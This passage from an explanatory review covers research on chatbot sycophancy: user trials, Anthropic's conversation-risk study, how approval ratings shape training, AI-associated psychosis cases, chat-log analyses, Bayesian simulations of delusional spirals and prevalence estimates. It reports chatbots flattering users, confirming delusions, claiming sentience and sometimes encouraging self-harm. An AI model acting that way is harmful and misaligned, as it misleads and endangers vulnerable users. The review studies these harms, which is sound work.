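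The finding that human conversation seems to take more effort comes from a separate experiment with 592 people. After one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, participants expected that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand the same problem would take more effort ($d = 0.18$). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough. Because participants were predicting the effort of a conversation they hadn't had, the experiment doesn't show that real conversations became harder over the three weeks.

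Compared with the neutral chatbot, three weeks of flattery did not reduce participants' intellectual humility (their readiness to accept that they might be wrong) or make them rate themselves more highly against the average person. They also felt no more certain of their views after each conversation. The trial therefore gives little support to the idea that flattery steadily inflates people's opinion of themselves, at least within three weeks and with a chatbot that remembered nothing between sessions.

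Another 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Its appeal doesn't seem to depend on people mistaking agreement for good advice.

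### How often real conversations put judgement at risk

Experimenters have to decide in advance how flattering a chatbot will be. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead examined 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models sorted the conversations, so that the researchers did not read them individually. They looked for three kinds of risk, which they call "disempowerment potential":

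- Reality distortion: the chatbot could lead the user to false beliefs, for instance by confirming a guess about what a partner secretly thinks.
- Value judgement distortion: the user hands moral questions to the chatbot, such as whether a friend is a bad person.
- Action distortion: the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for instance by sending a break-up message exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

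Anthropic published approximate rates for each level of severity:

| Type of risk | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Because programming makes up a large share of Claude's use, the overall rates understate the risk for someone who mainly asks for personal advice.

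The figures describe risk, and much of it may never have led to harm. For example, a person who asks for help with a difficult message may be happy with the result. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found such signs for beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, for actions in about 1 in 5,600, and for value judgements in none. These rates are probably too low, because few people return to the same conversation to report a regret.

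The classifier adds further uncertainty because it could rate a "severe" case as "moderate", or the reverse. Its ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. The rates also apply only to Claude, and other chatbots may have different users and respond differently.

Sycophancy was the most common route to reality distortion. The other two categories depend heavily on what the user asks for. Users often asked directly for a verdict or a script and seldom objected to what they got. Anthropic concludes that making Claude less sycophantic would not be enough. Even a frank, well-reasoned verdict could leave a user relying on the chatbot for moral judgement.

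### What users' thumbs reward

How users rated such conversations is the most relevant evidence about the effect on training. Sharma and colleagues applied the same categories to more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

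Thumbs-up ratings were below average when the risk had apparently become real, meaning that users had acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its value judgements in ways that did not fit their own values. The researchers often recognised these cases by the user's expressions of regret, which makes the low ratings less informative. Someone who has just written that they should have trusted their own intuition is unlikely to give a thumbs up.

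False beliefs were the exception, because users who had apparently adopted one, and sometimes acted on it, still rated the conversation above average. Most gave no sign of doubting the belief. Asking for ratings later could therefore help with bad advice, because its results eventually become visible. It would help less with false beliefs, because users can't mark a chatbot down for an error they still believe.

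This evidence is correlational, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker reply. Few users leave ratings, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. People discussing relationships might also rate more generously than people whose code doesn't run, although the researchers saw the same pattern within each subject area.

Users' preference for risky conversations doesn't automatically carry over to the trained model. The researchers also tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to tempt a chatbot into one of the three distortions, drew up to 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept the one the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more replies didn't change the share of risky ones much. In the formula for best-of-$N$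 selection given earlier, the covariance between whether a reply was risky and how it ranked was close to zero.

Raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would probably have done worse, but this result means the preference model did little to steer Claude away from such replies. The grader that classified replies as risky was also inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect in either direction.

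### Approval on either side of the default

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared users' ratings of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions, one put accuracy above agreement while remaining respectful, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. All four scored 53% or 54% on a general knowledge test. But when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version ended with 82% of its answers right, the default with 60%, and the most sycophantic with 9%.

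Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, each with one of the versions. Participants rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale, averaging 3.76 for the accurate version and 4.41 for the default. They also found the accurate version less respectful and less trustworthy than the default. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the default on any of these measures.

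The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, which happened in about 37% of discussions. Participants' confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the accurate version and 4% of those with the default. That difference was statistically significant, but the overall test across all four versions was just short of significance after correction for multiple testing. Some loss of confidence may be healthy on a contested question. In a second study, 198 people got feedback on emails from the chatbots, and their final drafts were about equally good whichever version they used. Users rated the accurate version lower, but there was no sign that it had served them worse.

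These results help to explain why two studies seem to conflict on whether people want flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, while most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose the sycophantic version. Conlon and Schwardmann added flattery to a chatbot that was already agreeable, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues removed validation from the alternative. People seem to dislike a chatbot that agrees with them less than they are used to, and to gain little from extra agreement.

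If so, training on approval would discourage developers from making a chatbot more independent than today's defaults, but would give them little reason to make it more flattering. This may be because companies have already tuned their models to be as flattering as users like. The pattern isn't universal, since OpenAI's users preferred the overly flattering version of GPT-4o in A/B tests before its release in April 2025.

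It is also unclear what participants disliked about the accurate version. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both its tone and its readiness to disagree, and the accuracy scores came from a separate test that participants never saw. If they disliked the tone, a developer could restore ratings by softening the wording while keeping the frankness. If they disliked the disagreement itself, the developer would have to accept lower ratings or stop training on them. An experiment could settle this by giving people the same correct but unwelcome answer in both cool and warm wording, along with an equally warm answer that agrees with them.

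## Severe harm in long conversations: cases, transcripts and explanations

The experiments on judgement found modest average changes in ordinary adults. In 2025, news reports, lawsuits and clinicians described much worse outcomes in people who had talked with a chatbot for weeks. Some became convinced of impossible things, broke with their families, were hospitalised or died. The evidence here comes from case histories, transcripts and simulations rather than trials.

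### A patient, an accountant and a lawsuit

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe a patient they call Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how language models work. She had a history of depression and anxiety but had never been psychotic, and she took a prescribed stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call, she began using GPT-4o and asked it, among other things, whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

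She continued the conversation through another sleepless night, urging the chatbot to use "magical realism energy". It warned that it could not replace her brother and that fully downloading his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy." Hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. The delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

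Three months later she relapsed. By then her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she had resumed long conversations with ChatGPT, and she had lost sleep because of air travel. The chatbot now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", but the belief about her brother returned. Pierre and colleagues conclude from her chat logs that the chatbot helped to form her delusions the first time, but that the second episode arose largely without its encouragement. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who was not involved, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* reports that Pierre prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis", which leaves the cause open.

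Eugene Torres, an accountant who has spoken publicly about his experience, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) summarises the press reports of his case. Torres had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Ketamine can itself distort perception, so his account doesn't separate the chatbot's effect from the drug's. His transcripts show that he eventually suspected the chatbot of flattering him. Allan Brooks, who believed that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, came to the same suspicion about his chatbot, but both men held on to their beliefs for a time afterwards.

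Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in August. They allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated him from his loved ones when he told it about his difficulties (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length ahead of his safety. OpenAI expressed sympathy and told Fortune (2025) that it was reviewing the filing.

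In October the family amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI relaxed its safeguards on conversations about self-harm in the months before Adam's death, and that this was intentional misconduct, not just reckless indifference. TIME (2025) reports that the change to the complaint could raise the damages. *News Alert* (2025), a summary from the plaintiffs' side, alleges that the company relaxed the safeguards twice, both times to increase engagement. If so, the pursuit of engagement influenced the company's rules about what the chatbot should discuss, separately from any effect of training on ratings. Many other plaintiffs have since sued. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed complaints against the company in one week of October 2026.

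OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work less reliably in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The company wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues suggest in *Technological folie à deux* (2025) that a conversation that runs for days builds up text unlike anything in safety training or testing, so good behaviour learned from short exchanges may not carry over. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announces updates for risks that emerge over time.

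### The chat logs of 19 users

The largest collection of transcripts from such cases is in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a March 2026 study of 391,562 messages from 19 people. Its researchers advertised for volunteers between September 2025 and January 2026 with a survey about how chatbots might unintentionally cause harm. They also received logs through journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group that has documented almost 300 cases. They left out logs that were not in English, were hard to parse or showed no evidence of delusions.

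A team that included a psychiatrist read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a message might contain:

| Category | Codes for chatbot messages | Codes for user messages | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 6 | 0 | The chatbot gives the user's idea historic importance |
| Relationship | 2 | 2 | Either party expresses romantic interest |
| Delusional content | 4 | 4 | The chatbot claims to have feelings |
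| Self-harm and violence | 6 | 2 | The chatbot discourages violence |
| Mental health | 0 | 2 | The user describes feeling alone |

Google's Gemini 3 Flash then applied the codes, reading each message along with the three before it. On a test set of 560 messages, it agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. It was less accurate on some rare codes. Two researchers read all 133 messages that it flagged as expressing violent thoughts and confirmed only 82.

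Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages and ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. More than 70% of its messages received at least one sycophancy code, but this figure overstates flattery as most people understand it. One of the codes, applied to 36.3% of the chatbot's messages, covers summarising what the user has just written, which good listeners also do.

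Users were confirmed to have expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. The paper gives two different figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts. One of the 19 participants died by suicide.

To see which behaviours went with longer conversations, the researchers fitted a regression of the form

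$$\ln R = a + bC + \text{adjustment for position}$$

where $R$ is the number of messages still to come and $C$ is 1 if the current message has a given code and 0 if not. A message with the code goes with a remainder $e^b$ times as long, so a doubling means that $b$ is about 0.69. The largest effect was the one for romantic interest mentioned earlier, more than a doubling. Remainders were also longer, apparently by at least half, when the chatbot had claimed to be sentient, and longer too when it had exaggerated its abilities or ascribed grand significance to the user.

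The adjustment compares messages at the same relative point in their conversations, where the number of messages still to come depends only on the conversation's length. Halfway through, a conversation of 200 messages has 100 left and one of 20 has 10. A positive $b$ therefore mainly shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations.

The chatbot often went along with romantic interest that the user had just expressed. Within three messages after a user expressed it, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. However, both may have been continuing a role-play that began earlier.

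A sample chosen for harm can't show how often harm occurs. It also can't show that delusions are common among people who report harm, because the researchers excluded logs without delusions. The sample had no logs from equally heavy users who stayed well, so it can't show whether flattery or claims of sentience distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones. If the chatbot also flattered users who stayed well in 70% of its messages, flattery alone would explain little. The logs omit most of what happened offline, such as lost sleep, drug use or a bereavement. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, but that may only reflect what people were using at the time.

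### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

A user doesn't have to reason badly to be misled by repeated agreement. Suppose a user gives an idea a 10% chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 9. The user assumes that the chatbot agrees with right ideas 90% of the time and with wrong ones 60% of the time. Each agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, meaning that it is one and a half times as probable if the idea is right. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, multiplies the odds by this ratio each time. After ten agreements, the odds and the corresponding probability are

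$$\frac{1}{9} \times 1.5^{10} \approx 6.4, \qquad \frac{6.4}{1 + 6.4} \approx 0.865$$

The belief passes 50% at the sixth agreement and reaches about 86.5% after the tenth. But if the chatbot agrees with everything, it is just as likely to agree when the idea is wrong, so the true likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief should have stayed at 10%. The user did the arithmetic correctly, and the only mistake was assuming that the chatbot was more likely to agree if the idea was right.

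Chandra and colleagues built a simulation on the same principle. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. A user who is 70% sure of an answer states it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two relevant facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the true answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the false one.
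3. With probability $\pi$, the chatbot reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, even if that means making something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each simulated user began 50% sure of the false answer, and each conversation lasted 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of $\pi$ and counted how often the user became 99% sure of the false answer at any point.

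A trusting user gives each report a likelihood ratio of (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5, as in the example above. Starting from even odds, the user becomes 99% sure of the false answer once the reports supporting it outnumber those supporting the true one by 12. With an impartial chatbot, this happens in fewer than 1% of conversations. It happened significantly more often even at $\pi = 0.1$, and in half of conversations at $\pi = 1$.

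The reason is a feedback loop. If $q$ is the user's confidence in the false answer, the probability that the next report supports it is

$$\pi q + 0.4\,(1 - \pi)$$

With $\pi$ at 0.8, this is 48% when the user is undecided and 80% when the user is 90% sure. Once confidence in the false answer passes 52.5%, the next reply is more likely to raise it than to lower it. The model has no built-in bias towards the false answer. Some users move towards it by chance and others towards the truth, and the chatbot's agreement then reinforces either belief. A chatbot that made things up at random also misled some trusting users, but fewer than the agreeing chatbot did at every level above zero.

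Requiring the chatbot to be truthful weakens the loop but does not eliminate it, because the chatbot can still choose which fact to report. When the user favours the false answer, the probability that at least one of the two facts supports it is $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$, compared with 40% for a fact picked at random. At the same $\pi$ of 0.8, the user now has to be about 76% sure of the false answer before the next reply is more likely to raise that confidence than to lower it. Fewer users reach that level of confidence, but some still do after reading only true statements.

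Chandra and colleagues then simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how sycophantic it was during the conversation. These users did much better, but the chatbot's agreement could still mislead them because it was still some evidence that they were right. If the user knows that $\pi$ is 0.5, agreement has a probability of 0.8 when the stated opinion is right and 0.7 when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is about 1.14, so each agreement is weak evidence, but the effect of many can add up. False certainty remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when $\pi$ was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, the chatbot flattered users so constantly that they noticed and stopped learning from its replies.

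Combining both remedies did not remove the effect either. A truthful but selective chatbot misled these informed users more than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect than fabrication.

The remaining effect is small, however. A user who starts at even odds, knows how the chatbot chooses its replies and updates correctly will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99. This limit is an average over the levels of sycophancy the user considered possible, and it follows from Bayes' rule whatever the chatbot does. A warning would therefore protect an ideal reasoner well. But Torres and Brooks kept their beliefs after suspecting flattery, which suggests that a warning protects real people less.

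The model also leaves out much that protects people. Its users have no friends, books or search engines, so all their evidence comes from the chatbot. They also start undecided, whereas most people would think it unlikely that they live in a false universe. Real people may not take a chatbot's opinion very seriously, and flattery didn't make people more certain of their views in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. The simulation shows that a delusional spiral can happen without faulty reasoning, but it can't show how often one happens. It also assumes the chatbot is sycophantic, so it doesn't test whether training on ratings made it so.

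### Whether user and chatbot drive each other

Dohnány and colleagues propose that a similar loop operates in real conversations. They compare it to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. The user voices a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, and the user becomes more confident. The chatbot then generates its next reply from text that includes the stronger claim. Two of the researchers have seen similar patterns in their patients, though they and their colleagues call many aspects of the proposal speculative.

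In 300 conversations simulated to illustrate this idea, a user began by wondering why colleagues hadn't invited them to lunch. More paranoid messages from the chatbot predicted more paranoid messages from the user, and vice versa. But GPT-4o-mini wrote both sides, and its instructions already made some of the simulated users paranoid, so the result is weak evidence about real people.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the loop in the logs of 19 real users from the chat-log study. They modelled the probability $P$ that a message endorses a delusion as

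$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{other}}\,z_{\text{other}} + \beta_{\text{self}}\,z_{\text{self}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets a baseline. Each $z$ is a running total of earlier delusional messages, from the other party or from the same one, in which older messages count for less. Each $\beta$ gives the strength of that influence. The half-life is the number of turns after which a message's influence has halved.

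| Influence | Strength ($\beta$) | Half-life in turns | Average contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages made the largest average contribution. A contribution of 1.09 multiplies the odds of another delusional reply by about three.

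When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, it fitted the logs significantly worse. This counts against the idea that the chatbots only echoed their users, but it doesn't prove that they changed anyone's beliefs. With some 390,000 messages, even a weak pattern will be statistically significant. Something outside the conversation, such as lack of sleep, could also make a user write more delusional messages for hours, and the chatbot's replies would then predict the user's messages without causing them. The program that labelled each message was also given the three before it, which may have made neighbouring labels agree more than they should.

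### Other clinical explanations

Psychiatrists have several other explanations, and more than one may be true of the same patient. They lead to different expectations:

| Main cause | What we would expect to see | Does it require training on human ratings? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | Beliefs grow after the chatbot agrees, and grow less with a chatbot that disagrees | No, but such training could make agreement more common |
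| Sleep loss | Symptoms follow sleepless nights, whatever the chatbot writes, and ease with sleep | No, though engagement-seeking replies could keep people up |
| Isolation | People with nobody to check their ideas do worse with the same chatbot | No, though flattery could draw people away from others |
| Existing vulnerability | Cases cluster among people with risk factors, many of whom would have become ill anyway | No |
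| A new theme for old delusions | Chatbots appear in more delusions, but psychosis becomes no more common or severe | No |

The idea that delusions take up new themes is old. In 1919 a psychoanalytic paper described patients who believed that a machine influenced them, in some cases through invisible wires, and later patients have built delusions around radio and television. If chatbots are only the latest theme, making them less agreeable wouldn't prevent any illness. Ms. A's second episode fits this explanation fairly well, since the delusion returned with little encouragement. Her first fits it less well, because a chatbot, unlike a television, can answer a user's questions about a dead brother. The explanation also fits less well for the nine chat-log participants who developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel, because their theories weren't necessarily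 about technology that talks and the chatbot supplied some of the content.

Vulnerability clearly matters in several published cases. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages when doctors diagnosed his psychosis. He started to spend most evenings alone with an AI chatbot only after six weeks of treatment with limited improvement. The chatbot can't have caused his illness, but it may have made recovery harder. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties and attributes his mania to substance use. The chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradicted medical advice, so it could have done harm even though the illness had another cause.

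Sleep loss came before both of Ms. A's episodes. It can trigger mania, but it is also one of mania's early symptoms, so a person who chats all night may already be falling ill. Isolation is just as hard to classify as a cause or a symptom, because people who are becoming psychotic often withdraw from others. A chatbot could contribute in either case by being available at any hour, even if its replies are frank.

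Many clinicians therefore combine the explanations. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. This is plausible but hard to refute, since almost any case has some of these factors. There is also little evidence to test it against. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual. The seventh tested chatbots on simulated users and found that the chatbots were more likely to reinforce delusions when users only hinted at them.

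Training on ratings is most relevant to the feedback loop, but it is only one possible cause of the chatbot's part in that loop. The strongest influence that Mehta and colleagues found was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which we would expect from any program that learned to continue text consistently. Ratings could matter more at the start, by affecting whether the chatbot first responds to an implausible idea with doubt or agreement. In Ms. A's conversation, the chatbot expressed doubt at first and later went along with her. Training on approval could explain that change, but so could her request for "magical realism energy" or the weakening of safeguards that OpenAI has described.

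## How common the severe harms are: clinical records and company data

Case histories and chat logs of severe harm can't show how common it is. Researchers have since looked for cases in hospital records and asked people about their acquaintances, and OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis. None of these counts separates illness that a chatbot caused from illness that would have occurred anyway.

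### Cases in hospital records

For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, which gave mental health care to 215,712 people between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. They looked for notes containing AI-related words and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two researchers then read the notes, removed accidental matches and sorted the patients into groups, and a third settled disagreements.

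That left 73 patients. According to the notes, 28 of them had used a chatbot in a way that made their psychosis worse, and the researchers classed these cases as AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use. The other 17 had used a chatbot harmlessly, for example to find recipes.

The 28 cases of AI psychosis amount to 0.013% of the patients, or about 1 in 7,700. Bergson and colleagues describe this figure as the rate among patients diagnosed with psychosis, but they divided by everyone in mental health care, most of whom presumably had other conditions. The rate among patients with psychosis must be higher. If one patient in 20 had a psychotic disorder, for instance, it would be about 0.26%.

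Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI without recorded use and 18% of those whose use was harmless. The differences are statistically significant, though the groups are small. The study doesn't report how many first-episode patients the centre treated, so its figures don't show what share of them chatbots harmed.

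Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that people whose psychosis is just beginning are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. If so, early illness leads to chatbot use, which may then make the illness worse. A more mundane explanation is that clinicians take a fuller history when someone first arrives with psychosis, so they are more likely to record what the person has been doing online.

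The chatbot rarely appeared to have started the illness. Bergson and colleagues judged that it had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases, become the object of a delusion in six, and triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in three. One case fit none of these categories.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. About 57% of the study period fell after the release, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases there. The excess could reflect harm from GPT-4o's sycophancy, but ChatGPT also gained many users over those years, and clinicians had more reason to ask about it. The researchers say their design can't establish the cause.

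An earlier Danish study, by Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group at Aarhus University, used a similar method. The group searched nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients' notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, and found matches for 126 patients. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences for 38 of them. The most common problem was delusions, in 11 patients (about 1 in 4,900 of all those in the search), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. The notes also described 32 patients who had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

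Østergaard calls these cases "the tip of the iceberg", although he thinks greater awareness among staff explains part of the rise over time. He had proposed in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions, and according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, many worried users and relatives have contacted him since. His group therefore expected to find cases in the records, and its own members decided which notes counted.

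He is probably right that both studies missed many cases. They could find only what clinicians wrote down, and *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that some patients mention using a chatbot but not what they told it. Suppose one affected patient in three mentions the chatbot and clinicians record half of those remarks. The records would then contain one case in six, and Vanderbilt's true number would be 168, not 28. The studies may also have counted some cases wrongly, because a clinician may blame a chatbot for an illness that was already getting worse on its own.

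Clinicians' impressions differ too. The Vanderbilt team began its search after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions. John Torous, a Boston psychiatrist who helped devise the categories Bergson and colleagues used for the chatbot's role, expected a wave of such patients after reading the news. But he says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that what he sees in emergency departments and clinics is very different from the press reports.

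### Signs of crisis in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and about 0.15%, including some of the same people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users around that time, according to *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, 2026). That works out to about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.2 million in each of the other two groups.

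To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like and had outside clinicians review its definitions. The guide on mental health covers psychosis and mania as well as milder signs, such as isolated delusions. The guide on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment that interferes with a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A detection system then flags conversations that seem to match. OpenAI doesn't publish the system's error rates, and people could check only a small part of its work. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with reviewing disturbing messages.

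A flagged conversation cannot establish a diagnosis because the system has only the text. A psychiatrist would also ask how long the symptoms had lasted, how the person was sleeping and coping at work, and whether drugs or a physical illness could be the cause. A novelist writing a paranoid narrator, or a woman describing her brother's breakdown, could use much the same words as someone who is ill. The system may also miss people who are ill because they hide their symptoms or have stopped using ChatGPT out of fear of it.

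OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms in order to catch enough real cases. With signs this rare, even a very low rate of false alarms matters. If $p$ is the share of users who really show the signs, $s$ the share of those users whom the system catches, and $f$ the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake, the published figure is

$$\text{flagged} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Quite different situations can produce the same 0.07%. The values in this table are invented:

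| Users who really show signs ($p$) | Caught ($s$) | Others flagged by mistake ($f$) | Total flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0875% | 80% | 0% | 0.07% | 100% |
| 0.05% | 80% | 0.03% | 0.07% | 57% |
| 0.01% | 80% | 0.062% | 0.07% | 11% |

In the last row, the system wrongly flags only about six users in 10,000, yet nearly nine in ten of its flags are mistakes.

The weekly figures can't be converted into yearly ones either. A rate of 0.07% a week could mean anywhere from 560,000 people a year, if the same people show signs every week, to 29 million, if they are different people each time.

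Vanderbilt's 0.013% and OpenAI's estimates measure different things, although Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's. Vanderbilt's figure is the share of mental health patients whose psychosis a chatbot had apparently worsened at some point in more than three years. OpenAI's is the share of all users who showed possible signs of illness in one week, whether or not the chatbot contributed to them. Anthropic's rates for Claude aren't comparable with either, because they are shares of conversations and don't measure signs of illness. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with its current ones, since its methods will change.

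### Asking people about their friends

In 2025 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to count cases without using clinics or company data. He asked readers of his blog to take a survey without telling them its subject, and 4,156 did so. As Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* explains, the main question was whether they or anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis. "Close" meant family, co-workers and their 100 closest friends, which Alexander took to be about 150 people for each reader. The readers reported 77 cases, so the rate was

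$$\frac{77}{4{,}156 \times 150} = \frac{77}{623{,}400} \approx \frac{1}{8{,}100}$$

Chatbots had been popular for about a year, so he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

Alexander checked the method by asking readers how many people close to them had an identical twin or were called Michael. The answers implied 0.3% for twins and 1.2% for Michaels, against true rates of about 0.4% and 1.3%. This supports the figure of 150. But people know their friends' names better than their psychiatric histories, and hidden episodes would make the estimate too low. Readers may also have counted a memorable case from outside their closest hundred, which would make it too high. If the cases had built up over two years, the yearly rate would be half as large.

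Alexander could classify 66 of the readers' descriptions. Six did not sound psychotic, for example because the person was only treating an AI as a romantic partner. Of the other 60 people, 19 already had a psychotic illness, 19 had other risk factors, such as using drugs that can cause psychosis, and 16 had picked up strange ideas but seemed otherwise normal. The remaining six had become fully psychotic with no known risk factor, and from these he estimated the strict rate at 1 in 100,000 a year. With so few cases, the rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 280,000 because of sampling error alone.

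The strict rate doesn't measure how much harm chatbots do, because it excludes people with stable bipolar disorder whom a chatbot pushed into a relapse and includes people who would have become ill without using a chatbot.

The looser rate also depends on the convention that a widely shared belief is not a delusion. Alexander points out that under this convention, a thousand people who each develop a different conspiracy theory with a chatbot might count as psychotic, while a thousand who adopt the same one from social media would not.

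### How many cases coincidence would produce

People develop psychosis whether or not they use chatbots, and among hundreds of millions of users, many will do so while using one. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies from around the world and estimated 26.6 first episodes per 100,000 people a year. Rounding this to 27 and applying it to 800 million users gives

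$$800{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{27}{100{,}000} = 216{,}000$$

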